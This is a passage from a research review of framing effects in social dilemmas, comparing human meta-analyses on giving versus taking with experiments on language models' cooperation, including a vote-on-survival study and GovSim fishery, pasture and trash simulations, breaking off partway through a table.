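A meta-analysis combines many experiments, which gives a more precise estimate than most single framing studies can, because their samples are small. Some meta-analysts average the difference in cooperation between two versions of a game within each experiment, which holds the rest of the experiment constant. Others collect the cooperation rate from every experiment, including those that ran only one version, and use a regression to see which features go with higher rates. The regression can draw on far more data, but the games it compares may differ in payoffs, participants and instructions as well as in their frame.

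Two large meta-analyses of group dilemmas rely mainly on regression, and neither isolates the effect of giving versus taking.

### Benefit wording in public goods games

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, identified 349 potentially relevant studies and kept 27, which covered 711 groups. Groups contributed more under positive framing (p < 0.05). They also contributed more when each token in the pool paid a higher return, when members could communicate and when groups stayed together.

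Positive framing here appears to mean Andreoni's benefit wording, since his is the only study in the sample whose title mentions framing. The sample doesn't include Park's follow-up or the 1998 experiment by Sonnemans and colleagues, which compared giving with taking. If Andreoni's harm sessions are the only ones with negative wording, the regression compares his 40 students in those sessions with the participants in all the other games. It would then check how unusual his result was, but wouldn't independently confirm it.

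Zelmer also found that groups contributed less when experimenters asked people to predict others' behavior before playing. The researchers in Bonn and Cologne might therefore have lowered cooperation if they had asked about beliefs first.

### A databank of cooperation rates

The largest pooled study of these games, *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), draws on the Cooperation Databank to analyze 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and linear public goods games. The *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* lists the features in the study's regression, which include group size, punishment, communication, payment and the year of the experiment, but not the frame.

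The feature closest to giving versus taking is whether players chose an amount or only whether to cooperate or defect. Players who chose an amount cooperated slightly more, by 0.118 on a log-odds scale (95 percent interval 0.034 to 0.201), or about 3 percentage points when cooperation is near 50 percent. But this category includes both contributions to a group account and withdrawals from a common pool, so the coefficient doesn't measure the difference in cooperation between giving and taking.

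The measure of conflicting interests is also the same in both frames. Jin and her coauthors calculate it from four payoffs: what a player earns if everyone cooperates, what she earns if everyone defects, and the most and least she could earn. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, these are 32, 20, 44 and 8 units whether people give or take.

The features listed in the regression together explain about 12.5 percent of the variation in cooperation rates between experiments. The remaining variance is 0.44, or a standard deviation of 0.66 on the log-odds scale. If an experiment's features predict 50 percent cooperation, results one standard deviation below and above that would be 34 and 66 percent. Comparing a giving experiment from one laboratory with a taking experiment from another therefore reveals almost nothing about a framing effect of 5 or 10 percentage points.

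In a second analysis, the researchers averaged differences within experiments for punishment but not for framing. The punishment result still helps in judging the size of framing effects. It is given as Cohen's d, the difference between two versions of an experiment divided by the standard deviation of individual choices. Across 214 comparisons from 91 studies, the option to punish raised cooperation by d = 0.60 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.71).

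The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, while a prediction interval describes where the effect in a new experiment is likely to fall. For punishment, the prediction interval runs from −0.64 to 1.84. If effects are normally distributed, punishment would lower cooperation in about one new experiment in six, even though its average effect is large and well established. We should therefore expect some disagreement about the direction of a much weaker influence, such as a frame.

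### Names for the game

A game's name can affect cooperation more than where the tokens start. The labels "Community Game" and "Wall Street Game" come from a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross. Gerlach and Jaeger (2016) note in *Another frame, another game* that the community label can double the cooperation rate. Punishment changes what players can earn, but in the pooled experiments it seldom has as large an effect.

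Other researchers have had mixed results with similar labels. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) reviews this work and lists four studies that found no significant effect and three that found effects in the opposite direction, including the experiment in Bonn, where the word "community" lowered contributions. This count can't provide an average effect, because it gives a small, inconclusive experiment the same weight as a large one, but it does suggest that doubling is near the top of the range of effects.

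A label affects people only through what it brings to mind, which may explain some of the variation. In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott propose that labels such as "community" and "stock exchange" change how strongly people think their interests conflict. If "community" suggests shared interests to one group of students and unpaid chores to another, the word could raise cooperation in one laboratory and lower it in another.

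People may also come up with their own label when the instructions contain none. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* compares the effects of these private associations with those of calling a public goods game "The Teamwork Game". If many people already think of teamwork when they read neutral instructions, adding the label will change little, even if what the game reminds them of influences their choices.

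### Taking from one other person

*Taking games* (Flage, 2024) is a meta-analysis that directly compares giving with taking in games where only one player chooses. It pools 39 experiments, with 123 effect sizes and 7,262 decisions. In the taking games, the money starts with the recipient, as it does in the "bandit game" that Haesevoets and colleagues used.

Players left recipients about 35.5 percent of the money when taking and gave them 27.5 percent when giving, a gap of 8 percentage points (d = 0.26, p < 0.0001). Haesevoets and colleagues found a difference of the same size. The pooled gap was larger when the recipient was a charity and when players had earned the money.

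This result qualifies the conclusion that framing matters only when people have to predict what others will do. If half of the 96 dictators in the experiment by Goerg and colleagues played each version, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.26.

Dictators are more generous when taking than when giving, as a reluctance to harm others would predict. This pooled effect also counts against Andreoni's warm-glow explanation, more strongly than the lack of a difference in Cologne did. In some group experiments, however, people cooperate more when giving, so something must offset that reluctance. Lower expectations of others and weaker reciprocity when taking could both do so, and neither applies to a dictator.

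Ownership differs too, because a player in a group has a share in the pool she takes from. In Flage's regressions, players took roughly 6 to 11 percentage points more when recipients could themselves take from somebody, though only nine of the 69 estimates in the regression data came from such experiments. Every player in a group dilemma can take from others, so people may feel less reluctant to take there.

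Flage also found that people take less when the money is hypothetical, by about 17 to 20 points in the regressions. This estimate is based on only six experimental conditions, but it is relevant to language agents, whose earnings are usually hypothetical too. Payment seems to matter less in group dilemmas, where Jin and colleagues found no clear effect of real incentives on cooperation in their regression.

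### Differences that pooling can't remove

In a pooled comparison, an apparent effect of framing may come from differences in how disciplines run their experiments. In the databank, experiments with psychology students are generally older than those with economics students (a correlation of 0.49), and they more often involve a simple choice between cooperating and defecting (0.46) and use deception (0.29). Psychologists have also studied taking from a commons more than economists have. A regression comparing psychologists' taking games with economists' giving games could adjust for recorded features of the experiments, but not for an uncoded sentence in the instructions.

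Averaging differences within experiments wouldn't isolate giving and taking either, because many of those experiments also change the wording from benefit to harm.

Selective publication is another difficulty, because significant results are more likely to be published. In Flage's data, 8 points correspond to d = 0.26, so individual choices have a standard deviation of about 30 points. In a single-round experiment with 40 people in each version, the gap between versions would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it would have to exceed about 13 points to be significant. If the true gap were 5 points and journals published only significant results in the expected direction, every published gap would be more than twice the true one.

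The databank analysis found little sign of publication bias when it tested whether small studies report different cooperation rates from large ones. But journals have more reason to prefer a clear difference between two frames than to prefer high cooperation rates over low ones, and this test would not detect that preference.

### The human baseline

Without a pooled estimate for giving and taking in groups, the baseline has to come from individual experiments. In ten comparisons, each person played only one version. Five are from Gächter and his coauthors, who ran four games with students and one with online workers. The other five are from Khadjavi and Lange, Dufwenberg and colleagues, Kotani and colleagues, Stoddard and Cox, and the comparison in Brandts and Schwieren that swapped the verbs. Nine of the ten gaps are positive, although several are small enough to be due to chance.

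In four more comparisons, two from Molenmaker and colleagues and two from Haesevoets and colleagues, every participant played both versions. The gap was negative in all four. Playing both versions may explain this, but psychologists ran all four experiments, so the cause could also be another practice common in psychology. In the larger Leiden experiment, the gap was already negative before students saw the second version.

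The table lists these results alongside those for the other kinds of frame. A positive gap means more cooperation or generosity under the giving or benefit version.

| What differs | Usual direction | Rough size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving or taking in a group, each person sees one version | More cooperation when giving | +5 points (median) | −8 to +16 points in ten comparisons |
| Giving or taking in a group, each person sees both | More cooperation when taking | −13 points (median) | −18 to −4 points in four comparisons |
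| Benefit or harm wording in linear games | More cooperation with benefit wording | +17 to +20 points where the effect is clear | Near zero in several experiments |
| "Community" or a business label | More cooperation with "community" | Up to double | No effect or a reversal in several experiments |
| Giving to or taking from one person | More generosity when taking | −8 points (pooled) | Larger for charities and earned money |

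The medians are rough because they weight every comparison equally, whatever its size or precision. A single-round experiment would need about 560 people per version to reliably detect a true gap of 5 points, far more than most of these experiments had.

A language model that starts each game in a new conversation most resembles people who see only one version, so the human result to compare it with is a gap of about +5 points in a linear game. Gaps of zero or +15 would also be ordinary. A model whose cooperation changed by 30 or 40 points depending on where the tokens started would be much more sensitive to the frame than the human groups in these experiments.

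## Controlled choice experiments with language models

A language model could show a large cooperation gap without responding to the frame at all, simply because it favors certain numbers. Suppose each player can give or take up to E tokens, and a model's average answer is a_G when giving and a_T when taking. Its cooperation rates are then a_G/E and (E − a_T)/E, so its cooperation gap is

(a_G + a_T)/E − 1

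A model that always answers 15 out of 20 therefore has a gap of +50 points, one that always answers 5 has a gap of −50, and one that always answers 10 has no gap. A tendency to favor certain numbers can thus look like a response to the frame or mask a real one.

### Canceling a number habit

Experimenters could remove this confound by asking all four of Van Dijk and Wilke's questions and averaging the two in each frame. An invented model that always answers 15 out of 20 would produce these rates:

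| Question | Answer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| How much will you give? | 15 | 75% |
| How much will you keep? | 15 | 25% |
| How much will you take? | 15 | 25% |
| How much will you leave? | 15 | 75% |

The average is 50 percent in both frames, so the gap disappears. This example is an illustration, not a published result, but the math is general. If the model always answers h, its cooperation rate is h/E for "give" and 1 − h/E for "keep", and these average one half for any h. The same is true for "leave" and "take".

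A real model might follow a habit in only a share q of its replies and respond to the game in the rest, where it cooperates at rate c_G when giving and c_T when taking. Averaging the two questions in each frame gives cooperation rates of q/2 + (1 − q)c_G for giving and q/2 + (1 − q)c_T for taking, so the measured gap is (1 − q)(c_G − c_T). If habit determined 40 percent of the replies, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 6. Habit alone could not create or reverse a gap.

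The remedy works only if the habit produces the same number after every verb. A model that outputs 15 for "give" and 10 for the other three questions would still show a gap of 12.5 points. Changing the endowment provides a second check. If the endowment rises from 20 to 30 and the answer stays at 15, the model is probably repeating a number, whereas an answer of 22 or 23 would keep the proportion about the same.

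In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide an amount between themselves and another participant. They varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (a model's standing instructions), and used ten neutral wordings of the task. Most models centered on an even split across these variations. Exceptions included Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

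An even split could reflect a preference for fairness or a habit of answering "half". The four questions can't distinguish these, because half of the tokens means 50 percent cooperation in all of them. Varying the multiplier on contributions would help. Students in the study by Haesevoets and colleagues gave more as the multiplier rose. A model that answers "half" at every multiplier may not be taking the payoffs into account.

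As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of current language models on payoff-equivalent giving and taking versions of a social dilemma. The closest experiment, by Montero-Porras and colleagues, tested GPT-5.4 and six other models on a contribution game and an extraction game, but the two games had different payoffs. A model's habit of answering with a particular number could also make the results misleading, because 15 is exactly a fair share in the contribution game but is more than the 11.5 tokens that would be best for the group in the extraction game.

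*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* also includes both kinds of game, but its extraction game has a resource that regrows and can collapse. The prompt specified the rule the model's partner would follow. This would be useful in a direct test because it leaves little room for the frame to change the model's expectations.

### Competitors and joint enemies

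Most framing experiments on models have changed the story around a game instead of where the tokens start. Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels ran one in 2023 and published it in 2025. Pairs of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instances played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. In each round, one player chose first and the other responded. Each player earned 20 points if both cooperated and 8 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator nothing.

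All three versions of the instructions had the same payoffs. The neutral version told each player that it was "together with another participant", the second that the two players had a joint enemy, and the third that they were competing against each other. Engel and Rand had used the same payoffs and frames with people in 2014, but their participants played only one round.

| Players | Neutral | Joint enemy | Competition |
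|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ten rounds | 97.0% | 86.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, ten rounds | 99.5% | 75.6% | 41.2% |
| People, one round | 74.3% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

The competition frame lowered cooperation by 58 points for GPT-4, 20 for GPT-3.5 and 17 for people. The joint enemy lowered it for both models but had no significant effect on people. The researchers had expected the two models to respond alike because they assumed both were trained on the same data. They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make GPT-4 more accurate and better behaved may have made its answers follow norms more closely.

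The size of the difference between GPT-4 and people is uncertain because the models' rates are averages over ten rounds. If one player defects early and the other retaliates, a small difference in the first round can grow into a large one. The models also cooperated almost fully in the neutral version, so their rates had more room to fall than people's did.

The models may also have inferred from the word "competing" what to aim for. A player who wants to finish ahead of the other has good reason to defect, since defecting against a cooperator wins the round by 28 points to 0. People in a laboratory know that they will be paid for their points, whatever the instructions call the game. The models received no money, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them to maximize their earnings, so the wording was one of the few indications of what counted as doing well. Starting the tokens in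 a common pool instead of private accounts would not suggest a new goal in the same way. The 58-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-4 would have responded to giving and taking.

In a second experiment, GPT-4 played with students in Cologne. The model chose first and the student second. There were 96 pairs in the neutral version, 106 in the joint enemy version and 102 in the competition version. Cooperation was lower than between two models, and the frame had a much smaller effect. The joint enemy version produced the most cooperation, whereas between two models the neutral version had. The frame had no significant effect on the students' choices, so the remaining effect came from GPT-4's.

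Many students defected in the first round, and GPT-4 responded by defecting too. In the neutral version, students who defected in the first round averaged 102 points over the ten rounds, while those who cooperated averaged 169. Constant cooperation would have earned each player 200 points and constant defection 80.

The researchers suggest that playing with a different kind of partner is a powerful frame that outweighs the wording. The model may also base its expectations more on a partner's actual choices than on a word such as "enemy". But even after adjusting for the partner's earlier choices, Engel and colleagues found that GPT-4 cooperated less with people than with another copy of itself. The model's role also differed, because GPT-4 always moved first against people but filled both positions when paired with its copy. The frame's effect in one kind of pairing poorly predicted its effect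 in the other.

### A vote on survival

In the broadest recent test, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to choose option A or B in a vote that decides who lives. Anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B dies if B gets less than half of the votes. Each model answered two versions of the prompt 20 times, with no memory of earlier answers and no contact with other models.

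One version, which I'll call the individual prompt for short, would be easy to confuse with its counterpart, so the difference needs spelling out.

The individual prompt begins by stating that every living human must choose. It then says explicitly that anyone who picks A will survive, and that "you will die" if you pick B and too few others do. The majority prompt instead describes what happens to groups. If most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most people choose B, "everyone will survive".

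Models chose B in 4.3 percent of replies to the individual prompt and 68.8 percent of replies to the majority prompt.

| Family | Models | B, individual prompt | B, majority prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | +85 |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | +84 |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | +80 |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | +71 |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | +66 |
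| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | +65 |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | +62 |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | +42 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | +38 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | +10 |

These percentages count refusals and other unusable replies as not choosing B, so they understate some of the shifts. Claude models gave such replies more than a quarter of the time. When they did choose, they picked A in all 210 replies to the individual prompt and B in all 200 replies to the majority prompt.

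The choices have the same consequences in both prompts, except that the majority prompt has no rule for an exact tie. The individual prompt makes it explicit that option A is safe, while a reader of the majority prompt has to infer this from two rules about majorities. The majority prompt also doesn't specify who is voting, and it mentions universal survival only in connection with B. Some models may have chosen B because they missed that A was safe, and the experiment can't distinguish that mistake from a greater concern for others.

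Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, but the vote isn't a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. If everyone chooses A, everyone survives, so the selfish choice does no collective harm. Choosing B helps only other people who have chosen B, and only if it tips the vote. A person might still choose B to protect others who do so out of kindness or confusion. The majority prompt mentions their deaths directly, which could make that reason more prominent.

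A preference for one letter can't explain the result, because option A was the safe choice in both prompts and a model biased toward A would choose B less often in both. In this respect, the vote is easier to interpret than a comparison of giving with taking, where a larger number means more cooperation in giving but less in taking.

The differences between model families are less certain than the overall shift. At the low temperature that Wang and Zhang used, 20 replies from one model are often nearly identical, so the number of models matters more than the total number of replies (3,280). The contrast between Mistral and DeepSeek is based on only three models from each, but it fits Affonso's finding that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or ability to reason.

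Wang and Zhang also hypothesized that framing effects are stronger when models can't communicate, because the models then have only the prompt to base their choices on. They didn't test this, because none of their conditions allowed communication.

### Smaller changes in wording

Other rewordings have had much smaller effects. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) used language models to repeat a Japanese experiment in which 162 students played prisoner's dilemmas for 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player could keep the money or send it to the other player, who would receive double. The students cooperated less as the stakes rose, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always defected.

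Polachek and colleagues also tested a second wording, which kept the same payoffs but called the choices "Strategy A" and "Strategy B" instead of sending or keeping. GPT-4's cooperation rate fell from about 8 percent to zero, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from about 6 percent to zero. The researchers call the effect on these models minor, but both rates were already close to zero and had little room to fall, so the small drop doesn't show that the models are insensitive to wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cooperated more often, responded less consistently to the change.

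Players started with the money in both wordings. A taking version would have been simple to write, since Goerg and colleagues had already used one with people.

The order of the games had a clearer effect. Each model played for all three stakes in one conversation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. They therefore seemed to cooperate less for more money, as people do, when the stakes rose from game to game, but more for more money when the stakes fell. An experiment that asked a model to give and then to take in the same conversation could produce a positive gap in the same way.

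In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used a public goods game with the same group size, endowment and return as the one in Nottingham. The players were Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Teo tested 360 combinations of wording (neutral, cooperative or competitive), temperature and other technical settings.

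On average, neither the cooperative nor the competitive wording significantly changed first-round contributions. But smaller models contributed more under the competitive wording than under the cooperative wording, while larger models contributed less, and these differences offset each other in the average. Teo's explanation is that only the larger models understood what the competitive wording implied. A study that tested one small model could have concluded that competitive wording makes language models in general contribute more.

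Training had a larger effect than wording. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, contributed more in the first round than models trained only to continue text. Teo suggests that instruction tuning gives models a cooperative starting point.

Teo also used a version of the strategy method. For each additional token in the others' average contribution, the largest model contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, depending on the temperature, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model only 0.12 to 0.23 more. This slope was 0.51 for the Nottingham students when giving but 0.33 when taking. Teo tested only the giving version, so it's unknown whether the largest model's slope would also be lower when taking.

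*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a "community project initiative" in which community members made investments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 percent of its tokens under the original instructions and 94.0 percent under the new ones. Its contributions were already near the maximum, so this shows only that the story didn't reduce its cooperation. For o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, the share of free riders fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent.

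The models' ranking did not change under the story, with o1-mini still defecting far more than Llama, so the researchers concluded that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behavior. But free riding fell by 24 points, which is larger than the effect of most frames on people. The new instructions also renamed the groups that players could join, calling a group whose members could punish each other "Accountable" and one without punishment "Independent", so the drop could have come from those names as well as from the community project.

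### Matching people's choices

A model can cooperate about as often as people do but for different reasons. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played two-person games with 121 different sets of payoffs. Each player always earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, but the payoffs varied when only one cooperated. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, while in others cooperating was also the best selfish choice.

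| Players | Average cooperation | Pattern across the games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | Closest to people's |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.8% | Close to the selfish solution |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | Higher unless betraying a cooperator paid best |

Qwen's average was 9 points from people's, almost as close as Llama's, which was 8 points away. But Qwen's choices largely followed the Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best selfish response to the other, and people's did not. Similarly, a model with a cooperation gap of +5 points might match the human baseline without sharing people's expectations or willingness to reciprocate.

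Llama's resemblance to people depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for only a label, its cooperation looked almost random across the games. A pattern began to appear when they let it write a longer answer and used Qwen to extract the choice. The pattern became clearer when the prompt guided Llama through the reasoning in steps, and clearest when Qwen also filtered out answers with faulty logic.

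Some of the match may therefore reflect the choice of method, since each refinement brought Llama closer to the human results. But Mistral and Qwen produced different patterns under the same procedure, so the method doesn't bring every model into line with people. The near-random labels also call for caution in testing giving against taking. If a small model can't calculate the payoffs before it answers, a gap of zero may only mean that it failed to process either version correctly.

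### Game structure and context

Since the early studies, researchers have asked whether models respond more to a game's payoffs or to the story around it. Lorè and Heydari (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, also by Teo (2026), reports that the study used four two-person games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and had no human participants. According to Polachek and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was sensitive to context, while GPT-4 responded more to the structure of the game.

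This seems to conflict with Engel and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 responded more strongly to the frame than GPT-3.5 did. But they kept the payoffs constant, so they couldn't measure how much either model would respond to a different game. GPT-4 could be more sensitive than GPT-3.5 to both payoffs and context. The types of context also differed, and being told to compete is closer to an instruction than most stories are.

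The later results also do not show that newer models are unaffected by framing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little in the stake-size experiment, but they cooperated so rarely that their cooperation had little room to fall. Many models in Wang and Zhang's much newer collection reversed their choices when the prompt changed.

### GPT-4's predictions about giving and taking

The study closest to a direct comparison of giving and taking examined GPT-4's predictions of what people would do. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments and asked it to estimate, for each experiment, how many of 1,000 imagined people would make each choice.

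Six of the experiments offered dictators an all-or-nothing choice and differed only in the verb used to describe it. The generous choice was to give, donate or boost in some versions, and to refrain from taking, demanding or stealing in others.

| Verb | People who chose generously | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
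| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most generosity, but not that "boost" would produce the least. It overestimated generosity by 22 to 32 points in every version. It estimated the difference between giving and taking much more accurately, predicting −7.5 points when the actual difference was −7.0.

GPT-4 was less accurate across the other experiments. The appendix contains nine more pairs of giving and taking versions. Across all ten pairs, GPT-4 predicted the direction of the gap correctly in six, little better than guessing, although several of the human gaps were so small that their direction may have been due to chance. The average predicted gap was about −9 points, close to Flage's pooled estimate of −8 for people. But two of the predictions were −42 points, and the other eight averaged about zero.

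Those two predictions came from a German study in which the actual gaps were −11 and −3.5 points. In the version with real money, GPT-4 predicted that people would give away 30.5 percent of the money or take 27.5 percent, depending on which they were asked to do. A habit of favoring certain numbers would produce similar predictions for opposite actions, but one pair of predictions can't establish that a habit was the cause.

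## Simulated communities of language agents

In most of the games that researchers have given to language models, every round starts with the same number of tokens. A fishery's stock depends on earlier catches, because fish caught this month can't breed for the next. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language agents could manage this kind of resource. They wrote three scenarios with the same underlying mathematics. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam later added a scenario about household trash, in which agents have to make an effort instead of limiting what they take.

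### Five fishers and a lake

In the fishery story, agents named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same language model, but each keeps its own memories. Every month, each agent privately chooses how much to catch, from 0 to 100 tons, and the program carries out the five choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program distributes the available fish at random, one ton at a time.

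A moderator then announces who caught what, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. Each agent then writes down anything it should remember for planning. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses permanently if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise, the simulation stops after 12 months.

The instructions say that each fisher earns $1,000 per ton and should try to earn as much as possible "in the long run over many months". They mention no final month, so even a selfish fisher has a reason to limit its catch.

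If the lake holds h tons of fish, the largest sustainable catch is h/2, because the remaining fish then double and restore the stock. A full lake of 100 tons can supply 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of the five agents. If each agent takes 11, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth harvest empties the lake.

A small difference in behavior can therefore produce a large difference in survival time, the number of months the resource lasts. If a fisher's fair share of the full lake is 20 tons, taking 10 is a cooperation rate of 50 percent and taking 11 is a rate of 45 percent. Human cooperation usually differs by about five points between the giving and taking framings. Here, the same gap means that the lake lasts the full year if every fisher takes 10 tons a month but collapses in the fourth month if every fisher takes 11.

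Communities that survive can also differ widely in how much they catch. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both sustained the lake's fish stock for 12 months in every run, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each over the year, while GPT-4-turbo's caught 109. The most they could have caught sustainably was 120 tons each.

### A pasture and a river

In the pasture story, the agents are shepherds who decide how many flocks to bring to a shared field. Each flock eats one hectare of grass, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution story, the agents own factories on a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1 percent of the water. The remaining clean water also doubles.

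All three are take-some dilemmas with the same numbers, so they can't measure the cooperation gap between giving and taking. They do show how much a cover story matters. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per story, with these average survival times in months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
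| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Nine other models, including GPT-3.5 and every Llama model, never had an average survival time above 1.4 months. A survival time of 1 means that the agents destroyed the resource in the first harvest, before they had talked to each other.

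GPT-4o did best overall, sustaining the resource for the whole year in 53 percent of its runs. It succeeded in 100 percent of runs with the lake, 20 percent with the pasture and 40 percent with the river. Testing only one resource could therefore be misleading. GPT-4-turbo would have seemed reliable in a test of the lake alone, but it failed in the second month of all five pasture runs.

Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents need to track only the fish, while in the other stories they must connect two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Most of the table fits this explanation, but Claude 3 Opus's results don't. The pasture and the river both involve two quantities, yet the model managed the pasture about as well as the lake and ruined the river in the first month of every run.

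The stories also describe the selfish act differently. Fishers remove something from a common stock, while shepherds feed animals they already own and factory owners make a product that happens to cause damage. Any of these differences could affect a model's choice.

The evidence for individual models is weak because the researchers set the temperature to zero, so five runs provide little more evidence than one. But six of the seven models in the table did better in the lake story than in either of the other two.

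A greedy newcomer also did more harm in the pasture than in the fishery. Piatti and colleagues let groups of agents run for three months, then added a fifth agent with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. Every fishery group still lasted the year, but the pasture groups collapsed after an average of 4.4 months, soon after the newcomer arrived.

### Selfishness or poor arithmetic

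An agent that empties a lake may be greedy, or it may not have worked out that 20 tons each is too much. To distinguish these explanations, Piatti and colleagues gave the models 150 short problems on each of four skills, such as predicting the stock after a harvest. When a model chose a catch alone, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Differences between models in their skill at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92 percent of the variation in their survival times.

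The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. The sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months, excluding cases in which a model had already survived the full year without it.

The prompt changes neither the options nor the payoffs, so by a strict definition it is a frame. But it also gives the agent the result of a calculation it would otherwise have to do itself. In another reproduction, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio et al. found that most of the improvement came from the numerical guidance rather than the moral principle. Abstract ethical prompts consistently did worse than prompts with explicit numbers.

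The cover story still affected the results when the number was supplied. Llama-3-70B had ruined all three resources in the first month. With the added sentence, it preserved the lake and the river for the full year in every run but still destroyed the pasture in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 12 months at the lake, 10.4 in the pasture and 2.2 on the river.

Conversation also helped. Without the group chat, the more successful models overused the resource about 22 percent more. In most discussions the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable amount, which would help any agent that had miscalculated that amount.

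### Catching fish and taking out trash

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment and got the same successes and failures for the models they retested. They also added a scenario in which five agents share a house where trash accumulates. An agent uses time and resources to take it out, and the house becomes unlivable if too much piles up.

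The selfish choice in this story is to do little and let the others clean. That makes it a give-some dilemma, in which the agents contribute effort, whereas the fishery is a take-some dilemma. The models lasted for these average numbers of months:

| Model | Harvesting fish | Removing trash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 |
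| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Seven of the eight models that failed in the lake scenario did far better in the house scenario. This would be a very large asymmetry in favor of giving if the two scenarios were the same game. Curvo and colleagues call them mathematically equivalent and conclude that agents perceive the two situations differently.

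The averages come from very few runs. The researchers mention five runs for their new experiments in the main text but three in a note on computing time, and the results fit three. Llama-2-7B's rate of surviving the full year was 0.3, which is one run in three after rounding and can't result from five runs. Mistral-7B's mean of 8.0 months and standard deviation of 5.2 match only one set of three whole numbers (2, 11 and 11), so one run failed early and two nearly lasted the year.

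### When 20 is the wrong answer and the right one

The code for the trash story is public, but the paper doesn't include the agents' instructions. According to its list of fixed parameters, the stock starts at 100 and doubles each month in all experiments. According to a note on the trash plots, the house collapses when the trash reaches 100.

Suppose leftover trash doubles exactly as leftover fish do. Starting from 100 units, five agents who all give the same answer produce the same stock in both stories:

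| Each agent's answer | Left after all five act | Stock next month | If it is fish | If it is trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Full lake, no income | Full house |
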